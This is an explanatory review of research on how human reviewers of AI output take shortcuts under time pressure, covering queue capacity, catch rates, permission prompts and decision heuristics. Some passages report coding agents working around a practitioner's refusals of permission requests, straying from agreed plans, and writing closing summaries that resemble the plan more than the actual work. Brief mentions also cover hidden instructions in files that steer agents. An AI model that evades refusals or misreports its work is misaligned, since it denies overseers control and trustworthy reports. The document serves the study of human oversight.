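# Heuristic shortcuts of human reviewers checking AI outputs under time pressure and high workload

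## Why reviewers of AI outputs cannot check everything

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, rejects, rates or corrects what an AI system has produced, or decides whether the system may take an action it proposes. Many organisations depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of errors in AI systems that work through long tasks step by step, cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They list the time available among the organisational factors that affect whether oversight works.

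Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company must approve or correct 120 customer letters before they go out. A language model drafted the letters, and each one explains a decision on a claim. A proper check takes about six minutes per letter, because she has to open the claim file, compare the amounts and dates, and read the policy clause behind the decision. Checking every letter this way would take about twelve hours, and she has only six.

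### Three review tasks

The insurance reviewer checks finished work. She can reread it as often as she likes, and a mistake in it does no harm until she releases it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated patient report does the same kind of work, as does a programmer who reads a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about coding agents, AI systems that write and change software over several steps on their own. The developers talked most about checking the agent's work afterwards and rarely watched it run.

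Companies that build language models pay people to score answers or choose the better of two, then train the model toward the answers people preferred. A rater's mistake goes into the training data rather than directly to a customer, and it nudges the model toward whatever the rater took for quality. If hurried raters keep choosing the longer answer, the model ends up producing longer answers.

People who approve proposed actions have to judge them before any result exists. For example, a coding agent that is about to delete a folder stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action. The person has to predict what the action will do, usually in the middle of a longer job, while the agent waits. Some actions cannot be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises governance frameworks for setting out what overseers must be able to do but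 including little about whether a person can realistically do it at each decision point.

Evidence about one of these jobs may not apply to another. A rater comparing two answers can see both on the screen, while someone answering a permission prompt may have only a single command to look at and their memory of what the agent did earlier.

### The capacity limit

The insurance reviewer's problem fits in one line. Let V be the number of items that arrive in a period, L the minutes that a proper check of one item takes, and C the minutes available. She can check everything properly only if

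V × L ≤ C.

Naito (2026, *Flow-by-Flow*) uses this condition to study patent examination, litigation and scientific peer review, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. In the insurance example, checking all 120 letters at 6 minutes each would take 720 minutes (V × L), but the reviewer has only 360 (C). Naito calls C/(V × L) the coverage ratio, which here is one half. The reviewer can check 60 letters fully and leave 60 unread, or spend three minutes on each of the 120.

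Whether the reviewer should check half of the 120 letters fully or all of them briefly depends on how much a short check finds. Suppose that 6 of the letters contain a mistake and that a full check finds 90% of mistakes. Sixty letters picked at random contain three mistakes on average, so she finds 2.7. Checking every letter for three minutes beats this only if such a check finds more than 45% of mistakes. It may well do so if most of the mistakes are wrong amounts, because comparing amounts is quick, but it probably won't if they are misreadings of the policy. She could also choose which sixty letters to check fully. If some visible sign, such as a claim above a certain sum, lets her pick a half that contains five of the six mistakes, she finds 4.5 on average. Leaving the other half unread is then sensible, as long as the sign is a good guide to which letters contain mistakes.

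If the queue doubles to 240 letters, with the same six hours and the same share of mistakes, sixty full checks on randomly chosen letters still find 2.7 mistakes, but the number missed rises from 3.3 to 9.3. A manager who counts only the mistakes found would see no change. In Naito's general version, reviewers of V items find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d), where p is the probability that an item contains an error and d is the probability that reviewers detect an error. Naito adds that institutions can respond only to the errors they observe.

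*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of queue growth at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. A reviewer who had only just kept up before and got no extra hours would be in the same position as the insurance reviewer.

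The time needed to review each item also varies. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they ask an agent to repair one fault, they feel they must review all the code again because the agent may have changed other parts of it. An item that goes through three rounds can therefore require three reviews. Naito divides the work on an item into identifying the type of statement (a fact, an inference, an opinion), judging it, and acting on the judgment, and argues that higher accuracy tends to reduce only the effort of judging. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

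As for C, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company, and the median respondent reviewed for 6–10 hours a week. At the low end of that range, a developer spends the insurance reviewer's 360 minutes on review over a whole week. An employer can hire more reviewers, but Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, the growth will use up a doubling of capacity in 2.6 years. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and limits the argument about growth to places with open submission. A hospital with a fixed staff and a steady caseload may keep pace.

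### Cues and shortcuts

A reviewer who is short of time looks for cues, which are pieces of information she can use to judge an item, such as whether the tests pass, the letter reads fluently, or the amount matches the file. Cue validity is the proportion of cases in which a cue points to the right judgment, out of all the cases in which it points to one. Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers and favours whichever one lists its sources. If only one answer lists sources in 100 of the pairs, and that answer is better in 80 of them, the cue's validity is 80/100, or 0.8. Pairs in which both answers list sources, or neither does, are not counted because the cue doesn't favour either answer.

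The reliability of a cue depends on the setting and can fall even when everything on the screen looks the same. For example, code reviewers used to be less strict with colleagues who had a good record. Some told Newman et al. that the record is less useful now because they can't tell how closely a colleague has engaged with AI-written code.

A shortcut, or heuristic, is a decision rule that ignores some of the available information to save time or effort. For example, approving any letter whose amount matches the file works well as long as the mistakes are in the amounts. Dhanorkar and colleagues initially disagreed about whether the shortcuts developers described were risky habits or ways of coping, and settled on calling them imperfect but necessary for a "good enough" review. People also adjust their effort to the stakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents,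 participants accepted low-stakes outputs more readily, and when short of time they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the agent had produced the result.

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without checking it enough, whether or not the recommendation is right. A radiologist who signs an AI report of a clear scan without opening the images shows automation bias even if the report is correct. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. It can occur without automation bias, as when a radiologist studies the images for ten minutes, still misses a bleed, and accepts the AI's wrong report.

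Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or type of item after many repetitions. For example, a reviewer reads the first permission prompt of the day but approves the fortieth, which has the same wording and button, without reading it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) applies the term to reviewers whose approvals rose as they reviewed more code from AI agents. Habituation is hard for an observer to distinguish from reasonable learning, because someone who has seen thirty-nine harmless requests has some grounds to expect another. It becomes a problem when the fortieth request differs from the others and the reviewer approves it anyway.

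### Deadlines, queues and memory

Reviewers who say they are too busy to check properly may mean different things. A deadline limits the time for an item or a batch. It can create time pressure, which means having less time than one would choose to take, even when only one item is waiting, such as a contract to approve before a meeting in ten minutes. When being slow has bad consequences, the effect is the same without a formal deadline. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

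A reviewer with a long queue can still choose how long to spend on each item. The insurance reviewer can spend twenty minutes on the first letter, but she then has less time for the letters at the end of the day. Her workload also depends on how difficult the letters are and what other tasks she has, so two people with equally long queues can have very different workloads.

Reviewers are also limited by memory. Some cues stay on the screen while the reviewer decides, but she has to recall others, such as an instruction the user gave an agent an hour ago or a function in a file she has since closed. Recall takes effort and sometimes fails, even when the deadline is generous and she has only one large item to review. The problem gets harder when several agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the planning and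 discussion behind a decision can be scattered across the agents' separate records, with no single log containing the full chain of reasoning.

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers about these burdens separately. Of the respondents, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 47% encountered sets of changes that were too large at least that often. Respondents who agreed that keeping up with the volume had been difficult outnumbered those who disagreed by 3.4 to 1. Because these are self-reports from a single company, they establish that developers experience each burden but not how much each one harms their judgment. The burdens also need different remedies. A later deadline gives the insurance reviewer more time but does not help her remember a policy clause she read an hour ago. Keeping the clause on the screen solves that problem but does not shorten her queue.

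### Catches, misses and false alarms

Measuring how well someone reviews requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer detects, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Both rates come from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out the theory for recommender systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, with the fault as the signal.

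The table shows four invented reviewers who each judge the same 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Items approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 990 | 99.0% |
| Checks carefully | 8 | 20 | 972 | 97.2% |
| Rejects clumsy wording | 1 | 27 | 972 | 97.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

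The careful reviewer and the one who goes by wording have the same approval rate, although the first catches 80% of the faults and the second only 10%. Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because the reviewer who approves everything judges 990 of 1,000 items correctly and the careful reviewer only 978. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) holds that effective oversight must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, the reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing.

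False alarms matter too, because each one takes up somebody's time. Of the careful reviewer's 28 rejections, 20 are of sound items. She could perhaps catch a ninth fault by rejecting anything slightly doubtful, but she would then turn away 80 sound items instead of 20. Signal detection theory treats that as a change in her bias (her readiness to report a fault), not in her sensitivity (how well she tells faulty items from sound ones). Time pressure could affect either. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less valid on average.

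The term "false alarm" can be misleading in the literature. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, uses "false alarm rate" for the probability of accepting incorrect AI advice after first disagreeing with it, which is a measure of overreliance.

When faults are rare, approval rates are high whether reviewers check carefully or not at all. A rise from 97% to 99% could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped looking. He et al. warn against reading much into the steady share of pull requests that their company merged, because a merge no longer reflects the same scrutiny once review becomes lenient or automated. At the fault rate in the table, a reviewer who judges 120 items a day meets about one fault a day, and any fault she misses is counted as an approval. To measure her catch rate, her employer needs to know in advance where some of the faults are. Reid et al. therefore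 recommend mixing known-bad outputs into the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch.

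## The shortcuts reviewers say they use

Reviewers can describe how they look for faults, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers for an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents for professional work at least once a week, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews yielded four shortcuts that developers use when they review an agent's finished work.

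### The plan in place of the work

Many developers draft a plan with an agent before it starts work, setting out what to build and how the parts connect. Some return to this plan at review time and, if it looks good, assume the work is good too. Reading the plan is much quicker than reading the code. One developer looks at the plan and the end result and ignores what the agent did in between. Another said that following every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", so he settles the requirements, design and task list in advance for the agent to carry out.

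The shortcut of reading only the plan fails when the agent departs from it, because the reviewer can't see the departure. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent running on four language models. The standard plan told the agent to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the fault, repair it, and check the repair. One model usually skipped the reproducing test, and another often left steps out or took them in the wrong order. Runs that fixed the fault had generally followed the plan more closely, so keeping to a plan is some sign of good work. All four models are more than a year old, and current ones may comply better, but users still complain about the problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of agent failures, and 763 of them (11.5%) described an agent leaving the expected course, such as a plan it had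 agreed with the user. That percentage is a share of complaints, not a measure of how often agents stray.

Comparing the plan with the agent's closing summary is a weak safeguard. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared summaries with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, though many of the missing actions may be trivial, such as opening a file. More worryingly, the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A match between plan and summary is therefore least informative when the reviewer most needs a warning. These measurements are rough, because the researchers used a language model to pick out the planned steps, and about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text.

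### Passing tests

Developers can check test results instead of reading the code. One interviewee has the agent run test cases they have agreed on and show him the results, because a bad result is easier to spot than bad code. He also knows where to look when a test fails. Another thought nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product was supposed to do.

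Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this shortcut as an assumption that passing tests guarantee correct code. Several of their interviewees were more cautious, saying that it depends on the quality of the tests. The shortcut fails when no test covers the faulty case. Suppose an agent writes code to calculate insurance payouts and leaves out a cap on dental claims. Every test with a claim below the cap will pass. If the agent also wrote the tests, misreading the policy could lead it to write both the wrong code and a test that expects the wrong amount.

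Many developers use tests alongside other checks. An interviewee in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants and security, called testing the main thing but did not consider the work done until someone had also reviewed the code changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 63% reviewed agent-written code by comparing the output with the requirements, 56% by inspecting the changes, and 38% by relying on automated tests.

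### Skimming

Developers also skim the code, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes, and stop at anything that seems out of place. One reads the name and inputs of every function before releasing code and questions any function that seems unnecessary. Another makes sure the agent hasn't missed important files. For large pull requests, he has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through the program.

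Reviewers can find an unnecessary function or a missing file by skimming, because both are visible without close reading. Skimming fails when the fault is inside a function with a sensible name. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% often received output that was plausible but incorrect.

Skimming the agent's explanations can also mislead a reviewer when the agent has misunderstood the task, because its explanation and its code may agree with each other and both be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time, and that he couldn't tell when because it always sounded confident. Three others took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent was going wrong. Length takes almost no effort to check, but it gives no warning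 about an agent that goes wrong in the first minute.

### Trust where knowledge runs out

Some developers accept the agent's work because they don't know enough to judge it. One said he had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Judging the code by its appearance saved him from learning Go well enough to know whether the code was right.

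This developer did spend time on the review, so a later deadline would help him only if he used the extra days to study Go. His shortcut may still be better than relying on his own opinion as a beginner, provided the agent writes good Go. It fails when the code contains a mistake that an experienced Go programmer would recognise, because he can't tell the faulty line from the others.

One interviewee gives the same prompt to two different agents and has more confidence in the result if their answers are similar. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, and using the same prompt makes that more likely. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10 of 100 tasks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on about 81 tasks and both wrong on about one. Even if they give the same wrong answer on that one, an answer they agree on is right 81 times out of 82, or about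 99% of the time. Now suppose misleading prompts lead both agents to the same wrong answer on 8 tasks, and each agent is wrong alone on 2 others. Both are then right on 88 tasks and agree on 96, so an answer they agree on is right about 92% of the time, hardly better than the 90% for a single agent.

### Permission prompts

Reviewers take different shortcuts when they approve an agent's actions in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

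| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Most respondents check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or makes an unexpected request (63.6%). Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant an agent read access than other kinds of access.

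Read-only access is a sensible sign that an action is harmless, since reading a file does not change it. But Wu and colleagues point out that reading can expose passwords and other secrets, and that a file from an untrusted source can contain hidden instructions that steer the agent. A command's name can also mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises everything in the script. Of the 290 user reports in that study, 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Another 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

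Refusing a request is not always a reliable check either. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily read permission prompts carefully. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

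### Haste, low stakes and repeated success

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews about when people stop checking AI output. The 12 interviewees, eight students and four working professionals, regularly used generative AI. One said that when rushing, they just need "to get it done, even if it is lower quality". Another would not use AI output directly in a high-value task. A third checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

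Salerno and colleagues heard similar accounts. One practitioner under a three-hour deadline described reading none of the code and instead testing the program and shipping it if it worked, a quicker check than reading. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable.

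However, only a long run of good results can rule out a fault rate that matters. If 7% of an agent's outputs were faulty, it would still produce forty sound ones in a row about 5% of the time. A reviewer who only skims also counts every fault she misses as a success, so her confidence in the agent rises partly because she is checking less carefully.

The survey by Wu and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that people check more when more is at stake. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers. But this compares different people, each of whom may still be more careful with a dangerous request than with a trivial one. Knowing about the risks wasn't associated with more caution either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy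 incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Adaptations or lapses

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the four shortcuts are "necessary adaptations", not laziness. In their view, developers satisfice, meaning they stop once the review is good enough. Some of the interviews support this. One developer lets the agent "run wild" when the goal is only a demonstration, while another approves every line of code that will become part of a larger system. Developers also give agents small tasks, which often finish within a minute, partly so there is less to review.

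The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that the shortcuts are less deliberate. One interviewee knew they were not checking and called it a problem of discipline, but another said that, when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A third resumed checking only after the AI cited a nonexistent article. People who don't notice that they have stopped checking can't be choosing how much to check to suit the task.

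The two studies probably disagree in part because they asked different questions. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers how they tested whether an agent's work was correct, and the developers described their methods. *Looks Fine to Me* asked interviewees about a time they had accepted output without evaluating it closely, so their answers were about lapses. The same person could truthfully describe both a testing method and a lapse.

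Lack of time is also only a partial defence of a shortcut, because a reviewer who must leave something out may leave out the wrong things. Dhanorkar and colleagues settled their disagreement by looking at why developers used the shortcuts, but a good reason for saving time doesn't make a cue valid. It matters more whether the reviewer knows where the shortcut fails and changes her behaviour there. The developer who would skip the code only if people vouched for the tests has identified the weak point, but the newcomer to Go can't, because he wouldn't recognise the failing case if he saw it.

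### The limits of self-reports

Interviews can show that a shortcut exists and what people think it does for them, but not how often they use it. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users, most of them at well-resourced companies, and do not claim that their findings apply generally. Surveys come closer, but they measure how many people use a shortcut, not how many decisions are made with it. Suppose 20 of 100 developers approve by default and receive 50 requests a day each, while the other 80 receive 10 each. Then more than half of all requests (1,000 of 1,800) are approved by default, although only a fifth of the developers work this way. People may also overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

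Self-reports are even less informative about missed errors, because reviewers can describe only the errors that came to light. A reviewer whose shortcut misses one fault in ten and one whose shortcut misses half may both say that it works, particularly if the faults surface months later in someone else's project. In the controlled study that followed the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers therefore planted defects in known locations.

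Interviews also cannot settle whether time pressure caused the shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues had no question about deadlines in their interview guide, although one developer mentioned the need to move fast without being asked. Salerno and colleagues report that 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skip their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload, but that answer combines three causes. People with plenty of time might also skip very long reasoning. To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to compare how people judge the same kind of item with and without one.

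## Theories of when people take shortcuts and what the shortcuts cost

Many theories of shortcuts build on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. Simon thought real people could not examine every option, estimate the probability and value of each possible outcome, and pick the option with the best total, as a perfectly rational chooser would. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes his alternative, satisficing, in which people set a standard for what is good enough, called an aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it.

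Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for one repair after another until she gets one she can use, and each takes her ten minutes to review. If 40% of the repairs meet her standard, she reviews 2.5 on average, which takes 25 minutes. If she raises the standard so that only 10% meet it, she reviews ten on average, which takes 100 minutes. With one hour before a release, she can review six, which gives her a 95% chance of finding a repair that meets the lower standard but only a 47% chance of finding one that meets the higher standard.

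Most reviewers judge a single item rather than choose among options, so they satisfice by running checks only until they feel sure enough. Simon's idea of satisficing does not specify which check to do first or how sure to be.

Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's limited capacity as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein complain that later researchers mostly studied the first blade. The structure of the task matters just as much to the insurance reviewer, because whether she can rely on comparing amounts depends on where the mistakes are, not on her own capacity.

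### Effort and accuracy

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson tried to measure how much effort a decision strategy takes. They broke each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding a number to a score, as *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) explains. The effort depends on the number and type of steps. People then trade effort against accuracy.

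A rater has to choose the better of two AI answers using three cues. From most to least valid, they are whether an answer lists its sources, whether it covers every part of the question, and whether its wording is plain.

With take-the-best, the rater goes through the cues one at a time:

1. If she recognises only one of the options, and recognition is a useful sign, she chooses that one. This step matters for cities or software products but rarely for two anonymous answers.
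2. Otherwise she reads the most valid cue for both answers.
3. If one answer has the cue and the other does not, she chooses the answer that has it and stops.
4. If the cue does not separate the answers, she moves to the next most valid one. If no cue separates them, she guesses.

A reviewer who uses tallying reads every cue, gives one point to the answer each cue favours, and chooses the answer with more points. Weighted addition works the same way, except that more valid cues add more points.

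Suppose a reviewer compares two answers on three cues, and each cue favours one answer or the other. Take-the-best needs only three steps, two readings and a comparison, because the first cue decides the choice. Tallying needs two readings, a comparison and an addition for each cue, plus a final comparison of the scores, which makes 13 steps. Weighted addition needs 16 because the reviewer must also look up the weight of each cue. Some steps also take much longer than others. The reviewer can see in a second whether an answer lists sources but may need ten minutes to find out whether the sources support it.

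The effort and accuracy account predicts that reviewers will switch to strategies with fewer steps as a deadline approaches or a queue grows, and will switch back when a mistake would have serious consequences. It is appealing because it explains the same person's careful and hasty reviews by a single trade-off between effort and accuracy.

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, object that this calculation is itself a decision, so people would need a strategy to choose a strategy, another to choose that one, and so on without end. A reviewer could avoid this by learning to repeat whatever worked last time, but this account does not predict what she will do with a kind of item she has never seen. Bröder and Newell raise a different objection, concluding from their experiments that choosing a strategy takes more effort than carrying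 it out, at least when people choose among a few options with all the cues on the screen. If so, an overloaded reviewer may stick with an unsuitable strategy, even a laborious one, because she has no capacity left to reconsider it.

Take-the-best may also be less simple than it looks, because someone has to work out the order of the cues. In the task of judging which of two German cities is larger, testing nine cues on all 3,403 pairs of 83 cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, reply that people can borrow an order that others have learned. A new reviewer does this by using the team's checklist. But if the team wrote the checklist for an earlier model, the cues may be in the wrong order for the current one.

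### Accept or reject

Most reviewers judge one item rather than choosing between two. The equivalent of take-the-best for this task is a fast-and-frugal tree, in which the reviewer asks one question at a time. At least one answer to each question leads immediately to a decision, and every answer to the last question does.

Suppose the insurance reviewer checks two things in each letter. Checking whether the amount matches the claim file takes half a minute, though a difference can be legitimate, for example when the company has deducted a fee. Checking whether the policy clause seems to support the decision takes three minutes. The amount differs in 60% of faulty letters and 2% of sound ones, and the clause seems doubtful in 50% of faulty letters and 4% of sound ones. Within each group, the two signs occur independently.

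She can arrange these questions in two ways. In the strict tree, she rejects any letter whose amounts differ and checks the clause in the rest. In the lenient tree, she approves any letter whose amounts match and checks the clause in the rest. The average results for 1,000 letters, 10 of them faulty, would be as follows.

| Tree | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
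| Strict: reject if the amounts differ | 8 | 59 | 3,420 |
| Lenient: approve if the amounts match | 3 | 1 | 580 |

Both trees use the same cues in the same order. The lenient tree is almost six times as fast because it approves 974 letters after the first question, but it misses seven faults instead of two. A reviewer short of time therefore has a reason to prefer early approval, whatever she thinks of the letters. With these figures, early rejection would be faster only if more than about 83% of the letters were faulty.

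### When one cue is enough

Ignoring cues does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose the three cues in the rater's task have validities of 0.80 for sources, 0.70 for completeness and 0.60 for plain wording, and are independent, so that an error in one cue makes an error in another no more or less likely.

A validity of 0.80 means the cue is right four times for every time it is wrong, so the odds are 4 to 1. For completeness they are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1, and for wording 0.60/0.40, or 1.5 to 1. With independent cues the odds multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the right weight for a cue of validity v is

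weight = ln(v / (1 − v)).

This gives weights of 1.386 for sources, 0.847 for completeness and 0.405 for plain wording. The weight for sources is larger than the other two together (1.252). If only answer A lists its sources, a reviewer using either weighted addition or take-the-best will therefore choose A, even when B is more complete and more plainly worded. If the answers don't differ on sources, the two rules still agree because completeness has a larger weight than wording.

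Now suppose the sources cue has a validity of only 0.75. Its weight falls to 1.099, and completeness and wording together can outweigh it. If they both favour B, the odds are 3.5 to 3 for B, so B is better in about 54% of such pairs. A reviewer using weighted addition would choose B, while one using take-the-best would still choose A.

The table gives the share of correct choices when all three cues separate the answers.

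| Validity of the sources cue | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.0% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.75 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Even where take-the-best is the wrong rule, a rater who uses it makes only 1.5 fewer correct choices in every 100. The two rules disagree in 19.5% of pairs, and the evidence in those pairs is nearly balanced. Tallying does as well as weighted addition in the second row because any two cues outweigh the remaining one, so the weights make no difference.

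Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006) proved in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons* that a weighted-addition rule is optimal for independent cues. But the rule needs the correct weights, which a rater has to estimate from a limited number of past cases. A simple rule can then do better on new cases because it requires fewer estimates. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's computer simulation of choosing the larger of two German cities, take-the-best was at least as accurate as every other rule tested, including multiple regression. They describe this as an existence proof that a simple rule can succeed in a real environment. It doesn't follow that take-the-best will succeed in AI review, where nobody has measured most of the cue validities.

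A cue's usefulness also depends on how often it separates the answers, not just on its validity. Suppose that in 10% of pairs only one answer has a wrong date, and that answer is the worse one in 95% of those pairs. A rater who uses this cue and guesses on the remaining pairs is right in 54.5% of all pairs. With a cue of validity 0.70 that separates 80% of pairs, she would be right in 66%. If she has time for only one cue, she should use the second, although take-the-best would start with the wrong date because its validity is higher.

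Gigerenzer and Goldstein's version of the rule also treats an unknown value like an absent one. If the rater has found that answer A's sources support it but hasn't opened B's, she chooses A under this rule. That is reasonable if she opened A's sources by chance, but less so if she opened them because A was on the left, since answers on the left would then be chosen more often for no good reason.

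### Cues that fail together

The calculation changes when cues tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose a reviewer must choose between two versions of a repair, A and B. Her own test on an old case favours A (validity 0.75). B passes the agent's tests (0.70) and seems complete on a quick read (0.60). If the cues were independent, the last two together would favour B by 3.5 to 1, outweighing the 3 to 1 odds for A from her own test.

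But the same agent wrote the code and the tests, so a single misreading of the requirement could make both wrong while B still looks complete. Suppose that whenever the tests point to the wrong version, the reviewer's quick read does too. Both cues are then right in 60% of cases, both are wrong in 30%, and only the tests are right in the other 10%. When the two cues agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 2 to 1. Her own test, which favors A, now outweighs them, and A is the better version in 60% of such cases. A reviewer who combined the three cues as if they were independent would choose B and be wrong more often than right.

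Take-the-best gets this case right because it stops at her own test and ignores the other two cues. It would do worse if she ranked the agent's tests first, since the rule has no protection against a misleading top cue. Katsikopoulos and Martignon found that when cues are dependent and the numbers of cues and options are realistic, take-the-best tends to be more accurate than tallying, although tallying is sometimes more accurate.

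According to the theory, a reviewer with time for one more check would do better to use evidence that the agent did not produce. A test by a colleague who has read the requirement would be more useful than ten more tests by the agent, because the colleague is less likely to share any misreading by the agent.

### When checking pays

The rules above help a reviewer decide how to judge an item, but she must also decide whether to check it at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the time a check takes with the time lost to a fault that gets through. Suppose a full check takes 27 minutes, finds every fault, and prevents a loss of 600 minutes. If q is the share of drafts that are faulty, skipping the check costs 600 × q minutes on average. The two costs are equal when

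q = 27 / 600 = 4.5%.

At an error rate of 2%, skipping the check loses an average of 12 minutes per draft, which is less time than checking takes. At 10%, the average loss rises to 60 minutes, so the reviewer should check.

The same reasoning applies to checks that miss some mistakes. In the insurance example, 5% of the letters contain a mistake and a six-minute check finds 90% of mistakes. Checking saves time overall if a mistake takes more than 6/(0.05 × 0.9), or about 133 minutes, to put right. A confusing sentence may take less time than that, but a wrongly refused claim probably takes much more.

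A reviewer can also check for part of the time. Lijo models this by assuming that, if a draft has a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The early minutes are then the most productive. With κ at 5 minutes, a repair time R of 10 minutes and a loss c of 600 minutes, some checking pays whenever the error rate exceeds

q† = κ / (c − R) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85%.

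This threshold is much lower than 4.5% because the reviewer can stop after a few minutes instead of committing to 27. Above the threshold, the best time to spend is κ × ln(q/q†), which is about 4 minutes when 2% of drafts are faulty and 12 minutes when 10% are.

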